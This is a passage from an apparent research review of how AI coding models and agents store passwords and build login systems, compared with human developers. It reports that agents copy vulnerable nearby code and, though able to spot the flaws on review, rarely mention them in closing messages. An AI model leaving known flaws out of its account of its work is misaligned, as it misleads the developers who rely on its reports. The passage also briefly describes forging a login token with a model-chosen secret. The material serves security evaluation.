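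The numbers are small, and a repair that used a safe function missing from the expected pattern would count as a failure. But existing code can also influence the style of a model's output. In a separate experiment on database queries, Pearce and colleagues added one vulnerable function to a program, and 17 of Copilot's 18 suggestions for the next function were vulnerable, compared with none of the 18 when the added function was safe. If something similar happens with passwords, tests that start from an empty file will overstate how securely models write code in old projects.

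Developers were not good at repairs either. Most of the freelancers whom the client asked to replace plain-text storage chose another insecure method.

### Why models improved

Pearce and colleagues blamed Copilot's weak hashing on the age of its training data. MD5 was once acceptable, then a single round of salted SHA-256 was, and unmaintained projects still contain both. On this account, newer models improved because their training data includes more code and advice written after these standards changed. Rashidi offers the same explanation, and it fits the results, since the models' lead over Stack Overflow was largest on password hashing and checking login tokens, where older answers often predate current practice. But neither study tested it, and the old code is still online for newer models to learn from. A proper test would compare models that differ only in the age of their training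 data.

The evidence that safe libraries help is more direct. In the Copilot experiment, 35 of 40 suggestions were insecure without a bcrypt import, compared with 5 of 21 with one. The Java results also suggest this, because the failures cluster in tasks that leave several security decisions to the caller. But safe libraries do not explain why Claude Code chose bcrypt.

The choice of framework does not explain that either. Ong and Vikati's agents passed 92–96% of tests for stated requirements in FastAPI but averaged 73–75% in Next.js. About half of that gap came from protections that FastAPI supplies automatically. Yet every session in both frameworks used a password hashing function.

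General training on security is the least convincing explanation. If it were responsible, other kinds of vulnerability should have become rarer too. Flood gives GPT-3.5 Turbo an overall security score of 57.2% and the much newer GPT-5.4 only 59.5%. Veracode, which sells security testing, reports in its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) a known vulnerability in about 44% of coding tasks, almost the same share as when its series of reports began. In Rashidi's study, the models that did well on password hashing wrote the secret key for session cookies directly into the program in 11 of 14 Python samples.

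More targeted training could still have contributed. Flood's score averages results across more than 200 types of weakness, so a large improvement in one of the best-known types, such as password storage, would barely change it.

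## Do models, like developers, have to be asked for security?

Developers in the Bonn studies protected passwords far more often when they were asked for security. Current models seldom need to be asked to hash passwords, at least when the request is for a login system, but they do need to be asked for much of the other protection, such as a limit on failed logins.

### One login application, four prompts

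Singh tested both on one small website with a landing page, registration, login and a dashboard for logged-in users. Five assistants built it in Flask, a Python web framework: Google Antigravity with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the free version of Cursor, OpenAI Codex with GPT-5.3, and GitHub Copilot once with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and once with Sonnet 4.6. The prompt required hand-written database queries, so the assistants could not rely on a library to make malicious input harmless.

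Each assistant received four prompts. The first was plain and did not mention security. The second only changed "clean" to "secure and clean." The third added a long list of rules that Singh had extracted from NIST's SP 800-63B-4, including salted hashing with a work factor, limits on failed logins and session timeouts. The last told the assistant to check earlier code against those rules, list what was complete, partial or missing, and fix the code.

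Singh then compared the code with a checklist and attacked the running applications by guessing passwords automatically, reusing copied session cookies and sending forged requests. The table shows how many of the five applications had each protection.

| Protection | Plain | "Secure" | NIST rules | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password hashing function | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Queries that keep user input separate from commands | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
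| Account lockout after failed logins | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Logout after inactivity | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Maximum session length | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Cookie withheld from most requests by other sites | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Copilot with Sonnet 4.5 hashed passwords with plain SHA when given the plain prompt, and with PBKDF2 when the prompt included the word "secure". This resembles the effect of the instruction on people, but every count in the table rests on one application per assistant, and Singh reports no repeat runs. If this assistant chose SHA half the time and PBKDF2 the other half, whatever the prompt, one comparison in four would still show SHA followed by PBKDF2.

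Most of the other gains from "secure" came from Copilot with Sonnet 4.6, which added the lockout, the inactivity timeout and four response headers that restrict what a browser may do with the page. The results for Antigravity and Codex hardly changed.

The rules helped far more, though this is partly circular. Singh built the checklist largely from the same NIST document, so the third prompt contained much of what the test checked. Some of the improvement was on items the rules did not mention, such as the four response headers that Codex added.

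Self-review gave the best totals, but it is unclear exactly what it did. Singh says the assistants reviewed code they had generated earlier, but also that every prompt ran in a fresh chat session. Self-review also gave the assistants a second attempt at the program, which might have helped even without the rules.

The checklist's row for explicit salt generation is misleading. Of the 20 applications, 18 fail it. Singh calls this a persistent weakness in some of the tools, but Flask's usual password helper and the common Argon2 libraries generate a salt automatically. The Bonn students who scored 6 with Spring's encoder would have failed this row too.

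The plain prompt may also have suggested some security, because all three prompts that generated an application specified "production-ready" code. They also specified an authentication system, which points to the password more directly than the Bonn registration form did. So Singh's result does not show what a model does when nothing in the request draws attention to the login.

### General reminders and specific rules

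*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test of prompt wording. Its 392 tasks cover 28 web back ends (the server side of an application), each in 14 combinations of language and framework. The model receives a formal description of the requests that the server must answer and writes the program. The benchmark then runs the program, checks that it works and attacks it.

Each prompt has three versions. The first does not mention security, and the second adds a general reminder to follow security best practices. The third adds an "oracle" reminder, which lists the weaknesses that the attacks will target. A developer could rarely write such a prompt, and Vero and colleagues include it only to estimate how much prompting alone could achieve.

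*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) gives the leaderboard figures as of October 2026 for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Prompt | Works | Works and resists the attacks | Insecure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 86.2% | 56.1% | 35% |
| General reminder | 84.7% | 66.1% | 22% |
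| Oracle reminder | 80.9% | 68.6% | 15% |

The general reminder added 10 percentage points, and the oracle prompt, which named the weaknesses, added only 2.5 more. The oracle prompt made the working programs safer, but fewer programs worked. Some of that loss may come from the tests. In Farinha's runs with added security requirements, one program failed because it required passwords of at least eight characters, while the functional test used "pass1".

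Singh found instead that a general request for security did little, but the two studies mostly measure different things. BaxBench uses attacks to find flaws in the functions that the prompt requests, while much of Singh's checklist consists of extra features that nobody requested. After a general reminder, a model can write a requested function more carefully and still not add a lockout.

Farinha's runs support this explanation. Opus 4.5 wrote each of the 28 back ends three times: with no reminder, with the oracle reminder, and with requirements drawn from a security manual. A text search found rate limiting in 16 of the 28 programs written with the requirements and in none of the others. It found login lockout in five programs, all written with the requirements. Not every back end has a login, and a text search cannot show that a control works. Farinha also wrote the manual and the tool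 that delivers it. But the difference between 0 and 16 is too large for chance, and it matches Singh's result that models add these controls when a rule calls for them.

Security warnings have to fit the task. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared warnings chosen for each task with warnings about random CWE entries. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, wrote C++ code that was safe 94.4% of the time with the chosen warnings and 14.1% of the time with the random ones. In Java the figures were 95.8% and 66.9%. A long list of security advice may therefore help little if it leaves out the weakness relevant to the task.

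Coding agents also respond to a general reminder. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 tasks built from 150 known vulnerabilities, most of them in public software projects. The agents had to rewrite missing code from a description that covered only what the code should do. Claude Fable 5 did best of the six tested, writing code that both worked and was secure in 25.1% of tasks. Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured hard cases, so this figure doesn't estimate how often everyday code is secure. They then repeated the test for four agents, adding one sentence that asked for secure code free of plausible vulnerabilities.

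| Agent | Working and secure, no reminder | Working and secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

A single sentence made the code from three of the four agents much safer, while the share of working programs barely changed. These agents could evidently already write safer code. Like the Bonn researchers, Farinha distinguishes failures where a model cannot implement a property from failures where it does not realise that the task requires it.

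Reminders address only the second problem, and only partly. Even with the added sentence, every agent failed more than half the tasks. The agents did especially badly when security depended on a policy that neither the description nor the reminder stated, such as which data a reply may reveal.

The security instruction multiplied the freelancers' odds of a secure first submission by about seven, while the reminder multiplied GPT-5.6 Sol's odds of success by about 2.6. These ratios cannot show that people respond more strongly to being asked, because the tests differed. The freelancers' instruction specifically mentioned passwords, and the researchers graded only password storage, counting any hash as secure. The agents had to work out for themselves which of many possible weaknesses applied.

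### Safety that a library leaves optional

None of the ten uninstructed Spring students used the framework's password encoder. Given Singh's plain prompt, three of the five assistants called the equivalent helper in Werkzeug, the library Flask is built on, without being asked. So models, unlike developers, don't seem to have to be asked for password hashing.

It does carry over to some other tasks. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer*, had 32 models write short functions in five languages from prompts with no security instruction. One weakness they tested was improper verification of a cryptographic signature (CWE-347), which matters for logins. After a user logs in, many servers issue a token signed with a secret key and check its signature on every later request. The code should also accept only a signing algorithm chosen in advance.

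Of the functions that worked, 73% in Go and 71% in C were insecure, compared with 4% in Python. The same models wrote the code in each language, but they used different libraries. The Python library requires the caller to specify an algorithm when decoding a token, so almost every Python sample did. The insecure samples in Go, C and JavaScript checked the signature with the key but accepted any algorithm in the HMAC family. This error is fairly mild, because an attacker would still need the key to forge a token.

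This comparison is close to the experiment that the Bonn researchers could not run for lack of a suitable framework, and it suggests that compulsory safety works far better than optional safety. However, the languages differ in more than their token libraries, and each figure rests on very few tasks because the 119 tasks are spread over 31 weaknesses and five languages.

A second example is closer to the unused Spring encoder. Programs often read settings from files in a format called YAML, and an unsafe loader can let a malicious file run code. Python's usual YAML library has a safe function, but only about one in five of the samples that Santos de Moura and colleagues inspected called it. Most used the unsafe loader, which the prompt had already imported. Across all the models, 80% of the working Python functions were insecure, compared with none of those in JavaScript, where the loader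 is safe by default.

Models sometimes write safer code when they have no library function to call than when they have a convenient unsafe one. When the task was to unpack an archive, the Python samples called a ready-made function without its safety filter, and the C and C++ samples copied an unsafe example from the prompt. The Go samples had no such function or example, and most of them included their own check that files stayed inside the intended folder. An insecure rate averaged over languages hides these differences and depends on the mix of libraries in the test as much as on the model.

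### Agents that copy existing code

Developers rarely start from an empty folder, and Pearce and colleagues' Copilot experiment showed that existing code works as a kind of instruction for the assistant. Coding agents choose which files to read, so they could in principle notice a bad example and avoid it.

Models often don't have to be asked for security. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks and changed only the security of the code nearby. In the first experiment, three agents wrote 96 web back ends, three times each, in a project that was either empty or contained up to five finished services that the new back end did not depend on. Compared with the empty project, insecure services lowered the share of back ends that both worked and were secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and secure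 services raised it by 4.4.

The second experiment used real C and C++ projects. Sun and colleagues removed code at the site of a known memory error and asked five agents to fill the gap. Similar code elsewhere in the project either contained the necessary safety check or lacked it. When that code lacked the check, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. The effect was probably so much larger here because the agents had to read the surrounding code to complete the task.

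The web experiment tested a weakness closer to password storage than memory errors. Sun and colleagues introduced one type of weakness at a time into the neighbouring services and measured how often it appeared in the new code. Poorly protected credentials (CWE-522) were among the three types that increased most. The benchmark's security tests check, among other things, whether the finished program stores passwords in plain text or with weak hashes. An old service that uses MD5 may therefore lead an agent to use MD5 in the next one, even if the same agent would choose bcrypt in an empty folder.

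Prompts changed how much the agents copied. In the C and C++ projects, agents wrote secure code more often when the surrounding code was secure. Telling them to follow the project's structure and style, as many teams would, widened that gap to between 39 and 55 percentage points. A warning not to bring in bugs from existing code, or a general security reminder, narrowed it to between 11 and 32. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in every run among secure code but in only 68% of runs among insecure code. In the web experiment, the warning also reduced the benefit of secure surrounding code, so it seems to have made agents copy less overall without making them better at choosing what to copy.

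When Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents to review the flawed C and C++ code they had just written, the reviews identified the specific flaw in 64–76% of cases, so lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle. Yet the five agents rarely warned of the flaw in their original closing messages. Claude Opus 5.5 did so most often, at 11.8%, and three agents never did. The agents resemble the uninstructed Spring students, who knew about hashing but left it out.

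A model can repeat old mistakes from memory as well as from existing code. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced a project's published code from memory, including its vulnerability. In their tests, agents did at least as well on security when they rebuilt a large part of a project as when they filled in a single function. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents filling a gap in existing code tend to reproduce the original flawed solution, while a larger job leaves them free to choose another design.

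### Which prompts an evaluation needs

None of the tests in this section used an instruction like the one in Bonn, where the students and freelancers were told to store the passwords securely but not how. Singh's "secure" and the general reminders don't specify what to protect, while the NIST rules specify both what to protect and how. An evaluation meant to compare models with people needs to include the Bonn wording as well.

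| Addition to the same functional task | What the result measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing, with the password as one field among several | Whether the model notices that passwords need protection |
| A request to store the passwords securely | Whether it chooses and uses a suitable method |
| A general request for secure code | Which protections it identifies without being told |
| Written rules with exact settings | Whether it can implement what the rules require |
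| A review of its own code against those rules | Whether a second pass corrects what the first one missed |

The task should stay the same word for word, without phrases such as "production-ready" that might suggest security. The self-review also needs a comparison in which the model revises its code without seeing the rules. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the rules helped or the model just benefited from another attempt.

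Testers should separate stated requirements from unrequested protections, as Ong and Vikati did. Twenty-five of their tests covered stated requirements, such as refusing access without a login token. Another eight covered unrequested protections, such as rejecting the one-letter password "a" or slowing down after 20 rapid failed logins. Once a prompt contains a rule about failed logins, the failed-login test belongs in the first group, and passing it no longer shows what the model does by default.

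Testers should vary the existing code separately from the prompt. Running five prompts in each of three projects (one empty, one with safe password storage and one that still uses MD5) makes 15 combinations, each of which needs many samples. If that is too many to run, testers should keep the four that pair the unprompted task and the Bonn instruction with the empty project and the MD5 project. These cover the developers' most common mistake and the setting in which models seem most likely to repeat it.

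## Which credential errors would a list of human mistakes miss?

A checklist based on the Bonn studies would cover whether code hashes passwords, and with what function, salt and work factor. The 12 applications that Ong and Vikati's agents built would do well on it, except that three used a low iteration count. But none of the 12 slowed down repeated password guesses at the login page, and nine let a user register with the password "a". Static scanners, which search code for known weaknesses without running it, found nothing wrong in any of them.

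The gaps in the checklist come from the Bonn task, in which participants stored user-chosen passwords. The researchers had dropped the login part, and nobody had to limit password guesses, issue login tokens or set up a database account, all of which coding agents routinely do.

### Passwords that models invent

An agent that sets up a database needs a password for it, and sometimes the model makes one up. *Vibe Password Generation*, published in February 2026 by the AI security company Irregular, measured how predictable such passwords are. Irregular sent "Please generate a password" to three models 50 times each, always in a new conversation and at a temperature of 0.7. The counts below come from the lists of passwords that Irregular published.

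| Model | Different passwords in 50 draws | Most common first character |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 | G (26 times) |
| GPT-5.2 | 49 | v (44 times) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | K or k (41 times) |

GPT-5.2 often offered several passwords at once, and its row counts only the first. Claude's most common password, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, appeared 18 times. GPT-5.2 repeated only one whole password, but 20 of its 50 passwords began with the same seven characters, `vQ7!mZ2`.

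Password strength is usually measured as entropy, in bits. A password with *n* bits is as hard to predict as a uniform choice among 2ⁿ possibilities. Irregular assumed an alphabet of 70 characters (52 letters, 10 digits and 8 symbols). If a generator picks each character uniformly from that alphabet, each one adds log₂ 70 ≈ 6.13 bits, so a 16-character password has about 98 bits.

For an uneven distribution, the entropy is −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the probability of character *i*. The first characters of Claude's 50 passwords give this result:

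| First character | Times in 50 | *p* | −*p* log₂ *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 26 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| k | 9 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| g | 7 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| x, T, j, K | 2 each | 0.04 each | 0.74 together |
| Total | 50 | 1 | 2.08 |

The first character therefore has about 2 bits instead of 6. Irregular repeated the calculation for the other positions and added the results, which came to about 27 bits for the whole password, or about 134 million possibilities. At the rate maxdha measured, one RTX 5090 could try them all against bcrypt at cost 10 in under four hours, so correct storage would do little to protect the password. The same card would need about 10¹⁸ years for a uniformly random password.

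Even 27 bits is probably too high, because adding up the bits for each position treats the positions as independent, and all 26 passwords that started with G continued with the same seven characters. An attacker would also try the most common password first, which was right in 36% of the draws (95% confidence interval 24% to 50%). A first guess at a truly random 27-bit password would succeed about once in 134 million attempts.

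Irregular also estimated the entropy of one 20-character password from GPT-5.2, using the probabilities that the model assigned at each step. It found about 20 bits, whereas a random password of that length would have over 120. One character, a 2, had a probability of 99.7%. OpenAI reveals only the five most likely options, and Irregular treated all the others as a single option, so the true entropy is somewhat higher.

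People also choose predictable passwords. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *The world's most popular passwords for 2026 have been revealed* that a variant of "123456" still tops the list. *Domain-Invariant and Language-Model-Assisted Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards* (2026) puts a set of typical human passwords at 28–34 bits, which is close to the estimates for the models, although the methods may differ. The main difference is that the models' passwords look strong. Several strength calculators, including the one in the password manager KeePass, rated one of Claude's at around 100 bits. A reviewer who would reject "123456" could easily accept it.

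### Random draws and random passwords

A password generator should give every character the same chance, but developers train language models to give high probabilities to text that resembles their training data. Sampling is random, but it still follows those uneven probabilities, so the result looks like a typical strong password, which makes it easier to guess. For example, none of Claude's 50 passwords repeated a character, whereas about 84% of truly random 16-character passwords from the same alphabet would repeat at least one.

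Raising the temperature does not fix this, because Anthropic caps it at 1.0 for Claude. The most common output came up in all ten draws at temperature zero, and still came up twice in ten at 1.0.

The solution is to get the characters from the operating system. It collects unpredictable physical events, such as tiny variations in hardware timing, and uses a cryptographic algorithm to turn them into as many random bits as a program needs. Even someone who has seen all the earlier output can't predict the next bit. The model only has to write one line of code to call this generator, and its biases no longer affect the characters.

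Coding agents can write and run that line, but don't always do so. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 usually used a secure generator when Irregular asked it to "generate" a password, but made one up when asked to "suggest" one. Some agents often produced a properly random password when asked for "a secure MariaDB server" (MariaDB is a database program), but sometimes invented one when asked for a MariaDB server and then a root user. Irregular gives no counts for these comparisons, so they show only that the wording can matter. An evaluator could easily reproduce this by asking for a database without mentioning its password.

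### Looking for model-written passwords on GitHub

GitGuardian, which sells software for finding passwords and keys in code, looked for model-generated passwords in real projects. It first collected 8,000 passwords, 200 from each of 40 models. It then used them to build Markov chains, simple statistical models that give the probability of each character based on the one before. A chain built from Claude's passwords gives a high probability to strings that resemble them. GitGuardian built one chain for each selected model, one for each provider or model family, and one for the whole collection.

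It then ran the chains on 34 million passwords that had appeared on GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026. It flagged a password as model-written if the model and provider chains gave more than 75% confidence and the general chain gave the password at least a minimum probability. About 28,000 passwords, or 0.08%, met these criteria.

That number could be badly wrong. When GitGuardian tested the chains on new passwords from the models, the chains identified the right model 55% of the time and the right provider 65% of the time. But GitGuardian did not publish how often the method flags a password that no model wrote. With 34 million passwords to check, a false-positive rate of one in 1,200 would produce all 28,000 results. GitGuardian left out xAI's models because they often write passwords like `P@ssw0rdS3cur3!2023`, which a chain cannot distinguish from weak human ones. People who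 type a "random" password by hand may also follow patterns like those of the other models.

Some of the flagged passwords are probably genuine. Of 8,700 commits (saved changes to a project) with a password attributed to Anthropic's models, 41 name Claude as a co-author. That is a small share, but the co-author label is optional.

The method must also miss some passwords. GitGuardian reports that the Claude Opus passwords in its collection always began with a lowercase letter, but 30 of the 50 that Irregular generated with Opus 4.6 began with a capital. The passwords a model tends to produce evidently depend on the prompt or settings, so a chain built from one set may not detect passwords from another.

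GitGuardian concludes that the problem is not widespread. Since a larger problem would help it sell its scanner, that conclusion is easier to trust than the exact count. But it covers only passwords that people or agents left in public code, not those in private systems.

### Signing keys and default accounts

Models also make up the secret keys used to sign login tokens. For Invicti's *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025), a researcher at the company, which sells a security scanner, asked various models for "production-ready" code and had them generate 20,656 web applications. Each model reused its own set of secrets, and `supersecretkey` appeared in 1,182 applications, nearly 6% of the total.

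The secret GPT-5 most often used to sign login tokens was `supersecretjwt`. In one of its applications, a restaurant ordering site, the researcher logged in as a customer, changed "customer" to "admin" in the token, signed it with that secret and got into the administrator's dashboard. The attack doesn't involve the stored passwords, so even perfect hashing would not prevent it. Many applications also came with ready-made accounts, such as `admin@example.com` with the password `password`.

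A test's prompts can hide these errors. Ong and Vikati's prompts told the agents to read the signing secret from an environment variable, a setting outside the code, and to make the program stop if it was missing. Their scanners found no hard-coded secrets, but the prompts had already told the agents how to avoid the most likely one. Without such an instruction, an agent may read the variable but also include a fallback value in the code. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes a test in which all three agents did this in a game application. The models Rashidi tested hashed passwords well but wrote session keys into their code.

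People have made this mistake for years, and Invicti believes models learned it from human-written code. The Bonn freelancers who encrypted passwords mostly built the key from the website's name. *Automated Detection of Password Leakage from Public GitHub Repositories* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) presents a detector for passwords that developers accidentally left in public code. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.65 million new hard-coded secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, but that total mixes code from people and models.

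IBM cites a GitGuardian comparison in which commits made with Claude Code exposed secrets more than twice as often as commits by people alone. The two kinds of commit may differ in size and type of project, so the assistant may not account for the whole difference. Hard-coded secrets still belong on a list of human mistakes, and the Bonn list omits them only because most participants had no secret to store.

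### Protections around the login

An older study shows that a login system can store passwords well and still lack many other protections. In *The Hidden Risks of LLM-Generated Web Application Code*, Dora, Lunkad and colleagues (2025) asked five models to write an online shop's login system in PHP. They explicitly requested security in the prompts, then checked each system against a list of protections.

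| Protections | GPT-4o | DeepSeek v3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password storage (2) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Authentication (11) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Sessions (8) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Browser security headers (12) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Four of the five systems used bcrypt or Argon2 with a salt and would pass a simple storage checklist. Only Gemini's system locked an account after repeated failures, and only Grok's system limited login attempts from one address. None offered a second login step, such as a code from a phone.

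The authentication scores make the systems look worse than they were. Each model lost three points for omitting a second login step, because the list also checks the type of step and whether there are backup codes. The list includes password expiry, which NIST advises against, as Dora and colleagues note. One of Grok's three points was for requiring both letters and numbers, another rule that NIST discourages. Each model also built only one system. But the lack of limits on login attempts is a real weakness. It makes predictable passwords more dangerous, since an attacker can try the ones a model generates most often without first stealing the database.

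Newer tools have the same gap. Singh's applications mostly lacked lockouts and session limits until the prompt listed them. SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* reports that five coding agents tested by the security company Tenzai avoided database injection but did badly on security controls. The agents in the Help Net Security article wrote code for limiting requests in every project but never connected it to the application, an error that a text search would miss.

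The Bonn studies did not test whether people leave out these protections as often as models do, and Dora and colleagues had no human comparison group. Developers who forget to hash a password unless someone asks may well forget a login limit too. Until someone gives people the same task, we can't say that only models make this mistake.

### Packages that don't exist

Models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. An attacker can register the invented name and wait for someone to install the package. This matters for login code because a password hashing library receives every password unhashed. A malicious library could copy them all while still returning correct hashes, so the stored data would pass every check.

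*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) examines 199,840 answers to Python and JavaScript questions from five recent models. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names in those answers did not exist, and all five models invented the same 104 names. *Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 19.6% across 16 models from 2023 and 2024, though the commercial models were already at about 5%.

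Actual attacks seem rare so far. Someone registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's study within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Neither study reports a separate rate for login libraries. That rate may be lower because the popular libraries are well known. Churilov did not test agents that can look up a package before installing it.

The human version of this error is a typing mistake. Attackers have long registered misspelled names of popular packages. Of the 104 shared names, 54 are one character away from a real package. Developers can also install an invented package without mistyping anything, by trusting a model's answer.

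An agent can avoid the risk by using only what comes with the programming language, as Codex often did in Ong and Vikati's test, but it may then have to write more of the security code itself. In two of its six sessions, Codex wrote its own code for login tokens. The Python version did not check which signing algorithm a token specified, and it compared signatures in a way that could leak information through timing.

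## How should one piece of password code be scored?

To calculate an insecure rate, an evaluator must decide which samples are insecure. The Bonn researchers scored programs from 0 to 7 for security, and later studies applied the same scale to code from ChatGPT and from developers using AI assistants. The scale was a reasonable way to grade code from 20 students in 2017, but it has serious flaws as a test of current models.

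### The 0–7 security score

Naiakshina and colleagues give password code one point for each of seven properties. To earn the iterations point, bcrypt needs at least 2¹⁰ (1,024) iterations. PBKDF2 gets half a point at 1,000 iterations and the full point at 10,000. The table applies these rules to five kinds of program that participants submitted in a later study, *The AI tool can’t make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026).

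| Property | SHA-256, no salt | SHA-256, random 128-bit salt | bcrypt, 64 iterations | bcrypt, 1,024 iterations | Argon2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password hashed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Password salted | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hash of at least 160 bits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Enough iterations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Memory-hard function | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Salt generated randomly | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
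| Salt of at least 32 bits | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Naiakshina and colleagues counted scores of 6 and 7 as secure. They deliberately set the thresholds low to avoid penalising students for following the standards of the time. NIST had once recommended 1,000 iterations of PBKDF2, and its draft of May 2017 recommended 10,000. For bcrypt they accepted Spring's default exponent of 10, although researchers often used 12 by then. Bcrypt's designers originally proposed an exponent of 6 for ordinary users, which gives 64 iterations and now loses a point.

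The rules set no iteration threshold for Argon2, but the student who scored 7 used 10 passes and received the iteration point. The published results don't list the memory setting, which largely determines the computing resources needed for each guess, so an Argon2 program that uses far too little memory could also score 7.

The score's main problem is that it adds up properties that cannot make up for each other. Three of the seven points are for the salt, so one round of SHA-256 with a good salt scores only one point less than bcrypt. But a single round of SHA-256 is not a password hash, "salted or not", according to the web page *hashing algorithms guide*.

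The point for hash length causes the opposite error. Four of Yardim and colleagues' participants used PBKDF2 with SHA-1, 65,536 iterations and a random salt, but scored 5 because their hashes had only 128 bits. The shorter hash doesn't help someone guess passwords in practice, because a wrong guess matches it by chance about once in 2¹²⁸ tries. These programs score the same as salted SHA-256, although each guess against them takes tens of thousands of times as much computation.

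### What a guess costs

The alternative is to estimate what an attacker would pay. The next table gives approximate guessing speeds for one RTX 5090 graphics card and the cost of a billion guesses at a single account. The costs are based on Specops' rental price of about $5 an hour for eight cards.

| Program | Score | Guesses a second | Cost of a billion guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256, random salt | 5 | 27.7 billion | $0.000006 |
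| PBKDF2 with SHA-256, 10,000 iterations | 6 | 1.4 million | $0.13 |
| bcrypt, 64 iterations | 5 | 152,000 | $1.14 |
| PBKDF2 with SHA-256, 600,000 iterations | 6 | 23,000 | $7.50 |
| bcrypt, 1,024 iterations | 6 | 9,900 | $18 |
| Argon2id, settings unknown | 7 | 61 | $2,800 |

The speeds for SHA-256 and for bcrypt at 1,024 iterations were measured. The figure for bcrypt at 64 iterations is half the benchmark speed at 32. The PBKDF2 figures are based on the assumption that each iteration takes two SHA-256 computations, and the Argon2id figure is an eighth of the speed CyberInsider reported for eight cards.

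Ordinary bcrypt scores one point higher than salted SHA-256, but each guess against it takes 2.8 million times as much computation. In one case the scores are in the wrong order. PBKDF2 with 10,000 iterations scores higher than bcrypt with 64, but each guess against it takes about one-ninth as much computation.

The 10,000-iteration threshold for a full point is badly out of date. OWASP's minimum for PBKDF2 with SHA-256 is 600,000, and Security Boulevard's *bcrypt vs argon2 vs scrypt vs pbkdf2 a 2026 decision framework* (2026) describes 10,000 as a value found in legacy code. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* recommends raising the cost factor as computers get faster, but this threshold was set in 2017 and does not change.

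The score also stops distinguishing programs once most of them use a password hashing function. Of the 80 freelancers in Yardim and colleagues' study, 42 scored 6 on their final submission and none scored 7. One of the 42 had used bcrypt with 65,536 iterations, which makes each guess take 64 times as much computation as the usual 1,024, but this didn't raise the score. Current models' scores would bunch together too. Codex's PBKDF2 code with 210,000 iterations and Claude Code's bcrypt code would both score 6, although only the PBKDF2 code misses OWASP's minimum. Organisations that must follow FIPS, the US government's cryptography standards, can't get the seventh point because PBKDF2 is their only approved option, according to Security Boulevard.

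Averaging scores makes this problem worse because it can hide unsafe programs. A model that uses Argon2 half the time and salted SHA-256 the other half averages 6, the same as a model that always uses bcrypt, even though half of the first model's programs are unsafe.

A pass-or-fail test avoids that, because good salting can't compensate for a fast hash. A program passes only if it uses a password hashing function, creates a new random salt for each account and sets the work factor at or above a named minimum. But the share of programs rated insecure depends heavily on whose minimum the evaluator picks. Of the 12 applications that Ong and Vikati's agents built, none fails NIST's old minimum for PBKDF2, three (25%) fail OWASP's, and at least nine (75%) would fail Whited's draft, which also allows bcrypt only in existing systems.

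Pass-or-fail scoring also gives a near miss the same score as a serious failure. Codex's 210,000 iterations would cost an attacker about $2.60 per billion guesses, while passwords stored in plain text can be read without any guessing. An estimated cost shows that difference, but it changes with hardware and rental prices, and it leaves out what an attacker saves across accounts when there is no salt. It is probably best to base the insecure rate on pass or fail, state the standard used and its date, and report the reason for each failure and the cost per guess alongside the rate.

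### Salts that the code never mentions

Many safe programs contain no code that creates a salt because their libraries add one. A check that looks for explicit salt code will give these programs a lower score.

Of the 18 applications that fail Singh's row for explicit salt generation, 17 pass the row for a strong password hashing function. The functions they use indicate how many of the 18 failures are likely to be real.

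| Function in the failed application | Applications | Is a salt likely to be missing? |
|---|---|---|
| Werkzeug's helper | 7 | No, the helper creates it |
| Argon2 | 3 | No, the usual library creates it |
| PBKDF2 or scrypt | 7 | Depends on how the code calls it |
| Plain SHA | 1 | Quite possibly |

The seven failures in the third row are uncertain because Python programmers can call these functions in two ways. Werkzeug's helper supports both functions and adds the salt itself, but Python's own hashing module requires the programmer to supply the salt, which could be a constant. So at least ten of the 18 failures are almost certainly false alarms, and perhaps only one is real.

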